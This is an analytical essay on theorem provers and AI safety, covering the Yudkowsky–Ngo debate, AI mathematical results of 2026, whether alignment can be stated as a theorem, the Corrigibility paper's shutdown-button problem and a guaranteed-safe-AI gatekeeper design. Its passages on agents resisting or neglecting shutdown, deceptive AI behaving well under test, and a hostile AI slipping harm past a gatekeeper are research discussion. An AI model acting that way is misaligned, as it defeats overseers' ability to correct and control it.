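Alice's box is meant to hold an AI that may be hostile. A different approach is to build a prover that wouldn't be dangerous outside a box. Yudkowsky discussed this in a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky didn't rule it out. He said that if proving theorems could save the world by itself, without anyone needing an explanation of them, this "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 forum post, collects this passage and several related ones.

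He wasn't endorsing a plan. He said he didn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody, and elsewhere in the debate he said he couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only mathematics. But he accepted that he could be wrong about this, and he would have changed what he worked on if someone had shown him the right theorem.

His example was the ABC conjecture, which concerns equations *a* + *b* = *c* between positive whole numbers with no common factor. For each equation, *r* is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *r* is larger than *c*, but in 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is 30 and *c* is 32. The conjecture is that *c* rarely exceeds *r* by much. More precisely, for any exponent *k* greater than 1, only finitely many of these equations have *c* > *rᵏ*. In 2021 most number theorists rejected the one well-known claimed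 proof.

Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of this conjecture. This scenario settles what to do with a theorem, but leaves open whether people could build the prover without first building something as dangerous as the AI they feared. He thought a plausible, though not certain, way to do it was to train "a shallow mind" by self-play until it had memorised an enormous number of simple patterns in proofs. A very wide memory and a very deep search might then make up for its lack of understanding.

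### Shallow and deep problem-solving

A deep pattern, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a way of solving problems that works in almost any subject. An agent considers what each of its options would lead to, scores the results, and picks an option with a high score. People do this when they chip stone handaxes, prove theorems or manipulate each other. An AI that learned to do it for mathematics might therefore be able to do it for other things. Yudkowsky compared this to training an AI to drive only red cars. It could drive blue cars too, because nothing it had learned depended on the colour.

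A shallow pattern generalizes less far beyond the examples it was learned from. For example, a prover might learn that a certain lemma often helps when the goal is an inequality between sums of squares. It could learn a million rules like that without learning how to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that human mathematicians constantly pursue goals, proving one result in order to get to another, while a collection of shallow patterns has no goals to guide it. He suggested supplying the guidance from outside, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure written by programmers looks ahead through them. He thought a prover built like this could plausibly be superhuman without being agentic, meaning without pursuing goals in the world, but he allowed that it might not turn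 out that way.

Ngo was more optimistic about an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do, but perhaps understood nothing else. He thought that people want power largely because evolution rewarded them for seeking it, and that training on mathematics wouldn't reward this. Yudkowsky replied that someone who doesn't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easy it is to get one without the other. Ngo accepted this but thought there was also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how skills work tend to lump them together.

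They were both arguing from general principles. Neither could point to an AI that did mathematics at the level they were talking about.

### Which kind of prover arrived

AlphaProof is probably the closest of the well-known provers to Yudkowsky's sketch. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's developers used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, and the prover then learned by trial and error from about 80 million formal problems. For a hard problem, it works on many variants and trains on the results before trying the original again. AlphaProof never has to persuade anyone or explain its proofs, but it relied on a general language model to write the formal statements it trained on.

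Later specialised provers have adopted more features of general models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) surveys several of them. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a search procedure like AlphaZero's with a component that reasons in ordinary mathematical language. Seed-Prover 1.5 was trained to use software tools. These systems do very well in competitions, and Aristotle and another prover, AxiomProver, have each formalised solutions to open Erdős problems. Specialisation still works, but the provers have become less narrow as they have improved.

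Specialised machinery may not matter much for research mathematics. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' work on Erdős problems, a basic agent that alternated between asking a language model for a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same problems as their most capable agent, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The ability to find the proofs therefore seems to have come mainly from the language model.

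The most famous results of 2026 came from general models. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all the results OpenAI released on 6 October came from giving a model a simple prompt. Three weeks later the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in every dimension. Hindustan Times reported that it also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. A prover built from patterns specific to number theory wouldn't help much with either problem.

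The way these models work is not very shallow either. About 10,000 cooperating agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in under four days, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* in the Czech business newspaper e15. RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* describes an Anthropic employee with no special mathematical training who asked a model to prove a famous hypothesis. The model ran the project by itself for a day and a half, dividing the work among 60 subagents with different roles and trying 650 ideas. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but two of the company's mathematicians confirmed the results it did get. Managing a project like this involves setting goals, delegating them and giving up on the ones that fail, and Yudkowsky hoped a prover could work without doing these things.

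In the debate, he and Ngo also touched on a rough test for shallowness, which is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Open research problems suit this test fairly well because the training data can't contain the solution, though it may contain most of what the solution requires. General models fail on most of these problems but have now solved hundreds.

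The Riemann proof is harder to interpret. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge says that he found a simpler setting in which two different ideas could be combined, and that Claude then worked out how to carry the method over to the actual problem by chaining together a number of steps that grows with the square root of the length of the sum being estimated. He presents this as the kind of leap that would astonish other mathematicians. He is the best witness to what happened, but he works for the company that makes Claude.

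Some of the successes look more like the result of wide search. In July Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that this "tells us essentially nothing". There are many polynomials to try, and machines are better than people at trying them. This explanation seems reasonable for a single formula that anyone can check, but it is less convincing for a proof that draws on most of modern number theory.

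Nobody knows how far these abilities extend beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof, in a comment thezvi also quotes, that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes this possibility seriously but also considers that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

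Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI research will speed up, but sees some luck in AI systems becoming superhuman researchers before they could act autonomously across the real world, even though companies were training them for both. If so, there may be a period when people can use superhuman provers without facing everything Yudkowsky feared. Snider's point is weaker if provers already run long projects by themselves, as the model with 60 subagents did.

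### Can developers build the prover safely and in time?

In Yudkowsky's example with the aliens, people only have to build the prover safely and in time, and building it in time now looks easier than it did in 2021. Understanding AI reported that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. If the world needed a proof of one particular theorem "only mildly far out of human reach", as Yudkowsky put it, people would have a real chance of getting it.

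Building such a machine safely looks harder. The strongest provers available are general models, so anyone who wants the best prover has to use the kind of system it is supposed to guard against.

Still, this doesn't show that a shallow prover is impossible. Companies wanted products that could do many things, so they had little reason to find out how far a pure prover could go. A specialised system might have proved the Riemann hypothesis with ten times the computing power, or it might have made no progress. The general models may have made a narrow prover easier to build, since they have produced a huge supply of checked proofs for it to learn from. e15 notes that AI developers already value these proofs as training data. But a prover trained on them might not stay shallow, because imitating the products of deep reasoning well enough might require learning to reason deeply.

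Alice's box is the other way to make a prover safe. It doesn't require the prover to be shallow, so a general model could run inside it. But the box only limits what comes out of one machine. The developers would still have a copy of a powerful general model outside the box, which they or a thief could use for anything, while a shallow prover would be much less dangerous if stolen.

### Turning proofs into money

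*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to supply the pivotal act that Yudkowsky's conditional requires. It adapts the author's earlier plan for an oracle AI to an AI that produces machine-readable proofs. The first step is to make perhaps $100 billion. This would pay for an international organisation that looks for dangerous AI research, persuades people to stop it, and helps to enforce an international ban. The author calls the plan stupid and hopes other people will improve it.

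The post suggests raising the money from mathematical results that could be valuable in fields such as finance, materials science and nuclear energy. The author argues that few people have listed such results because doing so takes expertise in both the mathematics and the industry, and because there was nothing to gain from a list without a prover. People worried about AI could prepare a list in advance, ready to use as soon as a prover arrived. The organisation would gather intelligence on dangerous projects, and the author expects the prover to help with this and with related work in computer security.

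The ban would come last. The organisation would seek recognition from governments, so that enforcement didn't look like one group imposing its will. Large state projects would be few enough to handle through diplomacy. Small groups would become a bigger problem as computers improved, so countries would also have to agree to limit available computing power, for example by allowing certain chips only in closely monitored data centres.

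One commenter objected that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The commenter argued that many clever people were already trying to make money with AI, and that a very rich person or a government could supply the funds sooner. The author agreed, and added that a rich backer wouldn't have to wait for a prover.

That concession greatly weakens the argument. If $100 billion from any source would do, the prover doesn't need to prove anything beyond human reach, and no theorem itself changes the strategic situation. The prover is then one of many ways to raise money. The post also doesn't name a specific theorem, so it isn't clear that any theorem is worth $100 billion.

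Another commenter warned that people would certainly try to steal or copy an oracle that made so much money. The author answered that it could sit in a shielded room with no internet connection, where only a state would have much chance of reaching it. But a state might try to steal a machine worth $100 billion, and a shielded room wouldn't stop a rival from training its own.

Events since then suggest that the author was right about the money. e15 reports that investors expect companies to pay billions for guarantees that chips, or the software in aircraft and power stations, will behave as specified. On 19 November 2026, the day before Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic held the largest stock-market flotation in history, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. But those investors were buying shares in a company that develops frontier AI,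 so their money is poorly suited to funding a ban on developing it. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* warned in 2022 that if people learned what such a prover could do, they would probably invest more in making AI more capable.

A determined owner could still spend the profits on inspectors and lawyers for the ban. But governments would have to agree on which research to forbid and let outsiders into their data centres, and it's hard to see how a theorem would persuade them to do either. The plan's author admits spending much less time on this part than on the rest.

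## Whether alignment can be stated as a theorem

None of these plans specifies which theorem would change the strategic situation. An obvious candidate is a theorem about alignment itself. If "this AI is aligned" were a mathematical statement, a prover could look for a design that satisfied it, Lean could check the proof, and the result could be used directly, without anyone having to turn it into money first.

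An anonymous commenter suggested something like this in March 2022, asking why a theorem prover couldn't solve inner alignment. MIRI had just published the last of a series of debates about AI strategy, and its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited readers to question the participants, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's head at the time.

### A theorem that returns an optimiser

To the commenter, inner alignment looked like a question about functions. A prover could work on it without knowing anything about people or the physical world, so it seemed a safe job to give to a very powerful machine. The commenter imagined asking for a proof of a statement like this:

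∃ *f* : (A → ℝ) → A, P(*f*)

Here A is a set of actions, and A → ℝ is the type of functions that give each action a number. The function *f* takes one of these value functions and returns an action, so *f* is an optimiser. P is a safety property. The commenter's example of P was that *f*, while running, never creates another optimiser that makes it fail at its original objective. With luck, the proof would contain an *f* that engineers could use.

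In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* thread, Yudkowsky answered that humanity would be much closer to survival if anyone could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, but that nothing works this way. The commenter asked whether the problem was that people couldn't state the theorem, that a proof wouldn't help much, or that searching for a proof was itself dangerous. A further reply, apparently also by Yudkowsky, said that the problem was stating the theorem. It added that the search might be slightly dangerous too, but that this hardly mattered if there was nothing to search for.

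Soares gave the reasons at more length. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An optimiser has the type (A → O) → A, where O is the set of outcomes. It takes a description of which outcome follows from each action, and it returns an action.
2. The natural property to ask for is that, given a correct description of the world, the optimiser picks the best action. A function with this property already exists. It is called argmax, and it evaluates every action and returns one with the highest value. Nobody needs a prover to find it, and it is useless in practice because there are far too many actions to evaluate.
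3. A more practical property is that the optimiser finds an action of at least a certain value with a limited amount of computing. Soares expected somebody else to end the world before anyone found a function with a proof of this, but he set that problem aside.
4. The practical theorem is still conditional. It guarantees a good action only if the optimiser receives a correct description of which actions have which value.
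5. Producing that description is an enormous part of the work of alignment.
6. So anyone who can produce the description, or can write "aligned" in mathematics some other way, has probably solved most of alignment already and could describe an aligned system directly.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the last two, which are judgements about how much work is left at each stage.

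### The best action in the wrong table

An example shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose an AI runs a town's waterworks and has three options. Its programmers score each option by how many bacteria it kills but forget that chlorine is poisonous.

| Action | Value in the programmers' table | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0: add no chlorine | 0 | −20 |
| 1: add the standard dose | 8 | 8 |
| 2: add ten times the standard dose | 9 | −100 |

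With only three actions, argmax is short enough to write out in Lean, along with the statement that it works.

```
def best (v : Fin 3 → Int) : Fin 3 :=
  if v 1 ≤ v 0 ∧ v 2 ≤ v 0 then 0
  else if v 2 ≤ v 1 then 1 else 2

def BestIsMax : Prop :=
  ∀ (v : Fin 3 → Int) (a : Fin 3), v a ≤ v (best v)
```

`Fin 3` is the type with members 0, 1 and 2, and *v* is a table of values. The statement is that, in every table, no action has a higher value than the one `best` returns. This is true because `best` returns action 0 if it is at least as good as both of the others. Otherwise, `best` returns the better of actions 1 and 2, which must beat action 0 because at least one of them does.

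`best` returns the standard dose when it is given the column of real values, but when it is given the programmers' column it returns the tenfold dose, which poisons the town. The theorem holds in both cases, because 9 is the highest number in the programmers' column. A cleverer proof wouldn't help, because the theorem doesn't refer to the real values.

More options make the problem worse. Suppose there are a million plans, none worth more than 10, and the table is correct except for one plan, which it lists at 11 but which is worth −100. Someone choosing at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking that plan, but an optimiser proven to find the highest listed value would pick it every time.

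The practical version in Soares's third step could do better. If the optimiser only has to find a plan with a listed value of 5 or more, and 100,000 plans qualify, choosing among them at random leads to disaster one time in 100,000. But the theorem as he describes it doesn't require a random choice, so an optimiser that always returned the highest-valued plan would also satisfy it if it was fast enough.

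### What a correct description would contain

Soares lists four things that make the description hard to produce. The known laws of physics are incomplete, so nobody can yet write down exactly what world the AI is in. Even with complete laws, an optimiser would need a much coarser description, in terms of pipes and people rather than quantum fields. Predicting the results of an action is difficult even with a good coarse description. Finally, somebody has to specify how good each result is.

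A coarser description is still needed even in a world with very simple physics. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a grid of cells that are either dead or alive and change according to a few fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Imaginary scientists watch this world through two sensors placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that crosses both produces the same readings at the second sensor 100 steps after the first.

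The rules of this world refer to cells but not to gliders, so scientists who cared about gliders would have to define them in terms of cells and then work out from two strings of bits whether one had gone past. That definition would take only a few lines. Nobody has defined "person" or "healthy" in terms of particles, and a waterworks AI would need such definitions or an equivalent. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by building an explicit world model and proving safety relative to it.

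Yudkowsky's usual test case is getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without destroying the world. The AI would have to invent and build whatever technology this requires. In the reply that is apparently his, he asks how anyone would state a theorem that an AI will do this, and says that anyone who can state it has "done 250% of the work required to align an AGI".

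A first attempt might require that at noon on a certain day the plate holds two strawberries with matching cells, and that at least eight billion people are alive. This statement needs formal definitions of a strawberry, a cell and a living person. It also permits a plan that locks up all eight billion people so that nobody disturbs the plate. Whoever writes the statement can exclude imprisonment, but must then think of everything else that people would hate as much.

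The 250% figure is a joke, but presumably it has a serious point. People could perhaps build a safe strawberry-making AI without understanding every part of what they were asking for, just as they explain tasks to each other without defining "person". To state a formal theorem, they would have to spell out those parts.

### Is stating the theorem most of the work?

A theorem that is short to state, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can be extremely hard to prove. If alignment were similar, stating the theorem might be a small part of the work, and a theorem prover could do the rest.

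Cryptography is probably a closer comparison, because cryptographers also have to define what it means for a system to be safe before they can prove anything. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked for an encryption scheme that would let a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry produced the first plausible scheme that allowed arbitrary calculations in 2009. Researchers knew fairly well what they wanted three decades before they had it, so writing down a desirable property can still leave most of the problem unsolved.

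Soares could accept this. He allowed that a much simpler theorem might be at the heart of a pivotal act, but he hadn't heard of one. He added that if somebody were going to finish formalising such a theorem in five years, we would expect to hear people today describing their conjecture and the details left to work out. His stronger claim covers only theorems of the form "here is an aligned AI", which, unlike the examples from mathematics and cryptography, have to refer to the world and what is good in it.

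Someone with a perfect formal account of good outcomes would still need an efficient way to search for actions that lead to them. Chess, for example, has a very short definition of perfect play, and argmax would find it, but no computer could finish the calculation. Soares calls this a remaining problem of capabilities rather than alignment. But developers currently get efficient search by training networks. If they used their perfect account as the score in training, they would still face the problem of inner alignment, which the commenter had asked about.

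The commenter replied to the strawberry example that the proposed theorem would let someone get two strawberries "definitely", but "almost certainly while destroying the world". The commenter argued that an *f* that pursued exactly the goal it was given would still be progress, because people can't currently build even an AI that reliably maximises paperclips, and whatever they train will end up pursuing a goal that is merely related to the one they intended.

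I think this is a good reply to Soares's list of difficulties, since none of the four prevents a theorem that holds for every value function. But the statement is still hard to write. The property P has to rule out dangerous optimisers inside *f*, so it needs a definition of an optimiser. If the definition covers anything that reliably moves towards some result, it forbids harmless parts of the program, such as a subroutine that sorts a list. If it covers only programs that explicitly compare values, it could miss a dangerous optimiser that works in some other way. The statement also has to require speed, because argmax satisfies P trivially by only evaluating actions one by one.

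It isn't clear that people would be better off with such an *f*, either. Anyone who had it could give it a badly chosen goal, and it would pursue that goal more competently than today's systems do. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts this sort of trouble for alignment work in general, because the reasoning that untangles an AI's internals well enough for people to direct it would also make it more capable. By Shah's standard, an easy way to make systems pursue stated goals could still be a large advance, because careful developers could choose modest goals, though careless developers would have the same tool.

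Language models offer a different way around the difficulty, one that doesn't require defining a person in terms of particles. A network is a mathematical function, so a formal statement can refer to one. Suppose V is a network that takes a description of a plan and scores how acceptable people would find it. Then "*f* returns a plan that V scores at 0.9 or above" is an exact statement, however messy V is internally.

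The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that language models have made it easier to specify what people want, and that Yudkowsky's older writing made this part of the problem look harder than it was. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky answers that even a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. He says nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything, with or without the black box. Barnett responds that his claim was only about specifying goals, and that it can be right even if inner alignment remains hard.

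Barnett seems right about the narrow claim that a modern language model would identify the problem with the plan to lock up eight billion people. But a theorem about V is only as reliable as V, which, like the waterworks table, contains mistakes that nobody has found. Barnett hopes that supervisors can stay in control because evaluating a plan tends to be easier than producing one, and because they can get help from tools that have no goals of their own. That may well work for plans that people can understand. For a plan full of unfamiliar technology, the theorem guarantees only that the plan passes V's evaluation.

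Yudkowsky's answer to Barnett also seems to conflict with the strawberry reply. If a perfect evaluator leaves most of the problem unsolved, then knowing what to ask for can't by itself be 250% of the work. The two positions are compatible if stating the strawberry theorem requires understanding how the AI works and how its actions lead to results, as well as which results are good. The theorem is about an AI doing something, so stating it probably does require all of this. But then "stating the theorem" includes nearly the whole problem, so it's less surprising that it is most of the work.

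The people who could write such a statement may have been working on other problems. A participant in the 2022 thread quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who hoped that as AI became dangerous, the best mathematicians would help analyse it and perhaps prove things about it. Hassabis had told Terence Tao that this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians still have no agreed alignment theorem to work on.

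### Attempts to write the statement

An alignment theorem doesn't have to mention everything people value. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines the problem so that people could solve it without building an AI that shared their values, if they kept superintelligent systems under control and got the work they wanted out of them. A theorem that a system lets people shut it down would be a step towards such a solution.

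Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to specify such a system in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible AI is one that cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. In the paper's setup, an agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed a shutdown button, then acts again. It has one value function, U_N, for its normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, makes sure any new agents it builds will shut down too, and otherwise does its normal work.

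The simplest idea is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1. The agent then gains 9 by keeping people away from the button. If the numbers were reversed, it would try to get the button pressed.

Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, pays the agent for what it loses. If *a* is the agent's first action, then after a press

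U = U_S + θ(*a*), where θ(*a*) = E[U_N | *a*, no press] − E[U_S | *a*, press]

and E means the expected value if the agent goes on to act as well as it can. In the example θ is 9, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. One can prove that it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

However, the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose maintaining the wire to the button lowers the value of its normal work from 10 to 9.9. θ adjusts so that the agent gets 9.9 after a press as well. If it neglects the wire, it gets 10. It will therefore neglect the wire, or build a successor that has no button, if doing so yields even slightly more value. The paper examines several proposals and concludes that none has all the desired properties.

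This small model has only two moves and a button, and U_S is assumed to capture "shutting down" without any account of how. In a real system, somebody would have to decide whether an AI counts as shut down if it has hired people to finish its work. Still, it is encouraging that writing the requirements formally revealed a specific failure that the researchers could then try to fix, which an informal promise to build a cooperative AI probably wouldn't have done.

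Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment organisation Orthogonal, aims for a complete goal instead of a partial property. Her proposal is called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A researcher receives a large file of random data (the question) and a little later saves another file (the answer). The formal goal refers to what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, which defines a function from questions to answers. A question could include notes from an earlier imaginary interval, so the researcher could in effect think for thousands of years, one short interval at a time. The final answer would be a value function for the AI to maximise.

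Leake's approach is attractive because she can leave "good" undefined and point mathematically to a person who could work it out. But the formula has to locate the two files inside a mathematical description of the universe. Since nobody knows the right description, the formula covers every program that might generate our universe and gives simpler programs more weight. The same string of bits could turn up in many places by coincidence or under an odd encoding, so Leake has had to devise definitions that exclude the wrong ones. She also has to define what it means to change the file and leave everything else alone. No computer can evaluate the formula exactly, and nobody knows how to build an AI that would pursue it.

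Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, has a proposal that infers the goal from a person's behaviour. In PreDCA, which she described in 2022, the AI looks through its hypotheses about the universe for agents that could have prevented it from existing. It picks out the user from among them, works out what the user wants, and helps. Kosoy therefore needs a formal definition of an agent with a goal. She measures how well a policy π pursues a value function U by

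*g*(π, U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π on U]

A goal scores 10 bits if one random policy in 1,024 achieves it as well as the agent does. Suppose an engineer at the waterworks faces ten different situations with three options each and makes the safest choice every time. A random policy would match this with probability 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, so the goal "keep the water safe" scores about 16 bits. "Make exactly these ten choices" scores the same, but it takes about 16 bits to write down, and Kosoy's method subtracts the length of the goal's description. As the engineer makes more choices, the second goal's description gets longer while the first's does not, so "keep the water safe" eventually has the higher score after the subtraction.

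This goes some way towards the definition of an optimiser that the 2022 commenter needed. It fits people less well than it fits an ideal agent, because people make systematic mistakes and want different things on different days. The method might mistake an engineer's bad habits for part of the goal. Kosoy's underlying theory, in its original form, also had an odd restriction that she calls the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen. If experiences are computations, a value function in that theory can't express the view that some suffering is worse than no experience at all, which most people would want to be able to express.

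Leake and Kosoy have written down far more than Yudkowsky's reply suggests. Large parts of their proposals are precise enough for a proof checker, or could be with more work. Their definitions may still be wrong, and the monotonicity principle shows how a definition can go wrong in a way that nobody would guess from its purpose.

### A proof that gives no method

A statement about alignment can also be true and provable but useless to engineers. People on internet forums have argued that an aligned superintelligence must be possible. The argument starts with a good outcome that some group of wise human advisers could bring about through their advice. Over any limited period, the advisers receive a finite amount of information and send a finite number of messages, so one could in principle write a table listing every possible input next to the advice they would give. A computer that followed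 the table would give the same advice and bring about the same outcome. A superintelligence could do at least as well, since it could decide to imitate the table and hold back its other abilities.

One can object that the advisers might not exist, or that a machine holding back most of its abilities isn't what people mean by a superintelligence. But even if the argument is correct, nobody could build the table. For inputs of only 1,000 bits, it would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰¹, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. More importantly, nobody would know what to write in it, because the proof doesn't give the contents of any row.

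The waterworks has a theorem of the same kind:

∃ *a*, ∀ *b*, real(*b*) ≤ real(*a*)

The theorem states that some action is in reality at least as good as every other. This is true whatever the real values are, because any finite list of numbers has a largest member. Lean would accept the proof, but the town still wouldn't know how much chlorine to use. The commenter hoped that a proof of ∃ *f*, P(*f*) would provide a usable *f*, but it can do so only if it constructs an *f* small enough to run.

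Yudkowsky has never claimed that aligned superintelligence is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that we could probably build one if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. An existence proof answers the people who think no such system can exist, but it doesn't show how to build one. The argument about the table applies equally to any outcome the advisers could bring about, good or bad, so it doesn't require a definition of a good outcome.

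## Safety proofs relative to a model of the world

A less ambitious theorem for the waterworks would be that the chlorine level always stays between two limits. Engineers could prove this if they also wrote down how chlorine behaves in water. The theorem could show that the AI running the works wouldn't poison the town with chlorine, though it wouldn't show that the AI was aligned.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen co-authors propose making powerful AI safe with theorems of this kind. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could threaten human survival, and the physicist Max Tegmark. They think that testing alone can't give enough confidence in a dangerous system. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. A deceptive AI might also recognise a test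 and behave well until it was over. They compare AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years when built in the 1870s. Better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier determines whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right, and produces a certificate that others can check.

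In the formal definition, the world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because engineers often can't put a probability on something but can put limits on it.

Suppose the waterworks measures the chlorine level once an hour, in milligrams per litre, and the AI then chooses a dose. Some of the chlorine reacts with dirt in the water and disappears. The engineers don't know how much, but they are confident that it is between 10% and 30% each hour. If *c* is the current level and *d* is the dose, the level an hour later is

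*c*′ = (1 − *k*)*c* + *d*, with *k* anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

The specification is that the level always stays between 0.5 and 4.

A fixed dose of 0.3 meets this specification. If the level is at most 4 now, in an hour it will be at most 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 = 3.9. If it is at least 0.5 now, in an hour it will be at least 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A level that starts within the limits therefore always stays within them, even if *k* changes every hour in the worst possible way.

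Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, calls a model like this a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post from early 2025, that such a model has to be accurate but needn't be exact. The engineers can use their model to rule out a dangerous chlorine level tomorrow, though not to predict what the level will be.

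If a model allows too many possibilities, though, engineers can't prove anything useful with it. Suppose the engineers widen the range for *k* to between 5% and 50%. A fixed dose must now be at most 0.2 to keep the level below 4, but at least 0.25 to keep it above 0.5. No fixed dose meets both limits, although 0.3 might work in the actual pipes.

Many guarantees have to be probabilistic, because pumps and sensors sometimes fail. The general form is

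Under model W, Pr[the system violates the specification] ≤ ε.

If W allows several probability distributions, the bound has to hold for the worst of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a system can combine a level 3 world model with a level 9 verifier.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
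|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges decide case by case | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned model of causes and probabilities, which developers test against scientists' models | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for properties that are easy to formalise | Tests with randomly varied details |
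| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
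| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 10 isn't essential if there is a formal proof, since people can rely on a small proof checker without reading the proof. The network that scores plans by how acceptable people would find them belongs to a level 4 specification. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a level 7 specification, which would be a complete account of what people value.

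Theorem provers mainly help with the verifier. They have improved greatly since 2024, so level 9 now looks more attainable for many systems. But even finding proofs a thousand times faster would not tell us how quickly chlorine decays or which effects people would object to.

### The gatekeeper

In a guaranteed safe system, the AI can act on the world only through a gatekeeper, which blocks any proposed action the verifier hasn't approved.

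Suppose the chlorine level is 2 and the AI proposes a dose of 3. The level in an hour would be between 4.4 and 4.8, so the gatekeeper rejects the dose. If the AI proposes 1, the level will be between 2.4 and 2.8, and the gatekeeper accepts it. If the AI proposes nothing acceptable in time, a simple backup program adds 0.3.

Since the backup dose of 0.3 keeps any acceptable level acceptable forever, the gatekeeper only has to check that the AI's next dose leaves the level between 0.5 and 4. It doesn't have to predict the AI's later doses. Ammann describes a general version of this design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which a powerful controller can take any action from which a more conservative one could still recover. For a self-driving car, the backup might have to steer onto the hard shoulder, because switching off the controller at speed would itself be dangerous.

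The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or what goal it has. An AI whose goal is to poison the town must pass the same gatekeeper as one whose goal is to save money on chlorine. Much of the appeal is that this avoids the problem of inner alignment without having to solve it. The setup resembles Alice's box, except that the AI outputs a useful action as well as a proof.

It also lets out more information than Alice would have allowed. A hostile AI could choose among the acceptable doses, which probably does little harm. If the output is a long program or a design for a machine, the AI has far more choice and could include something harmful that the specification doesn't cover. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification, or at least limiting how many alternatives the AI can choose from. This works well for a timetable with one cheapest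 arrangement, but many different programs can usually do the same job.

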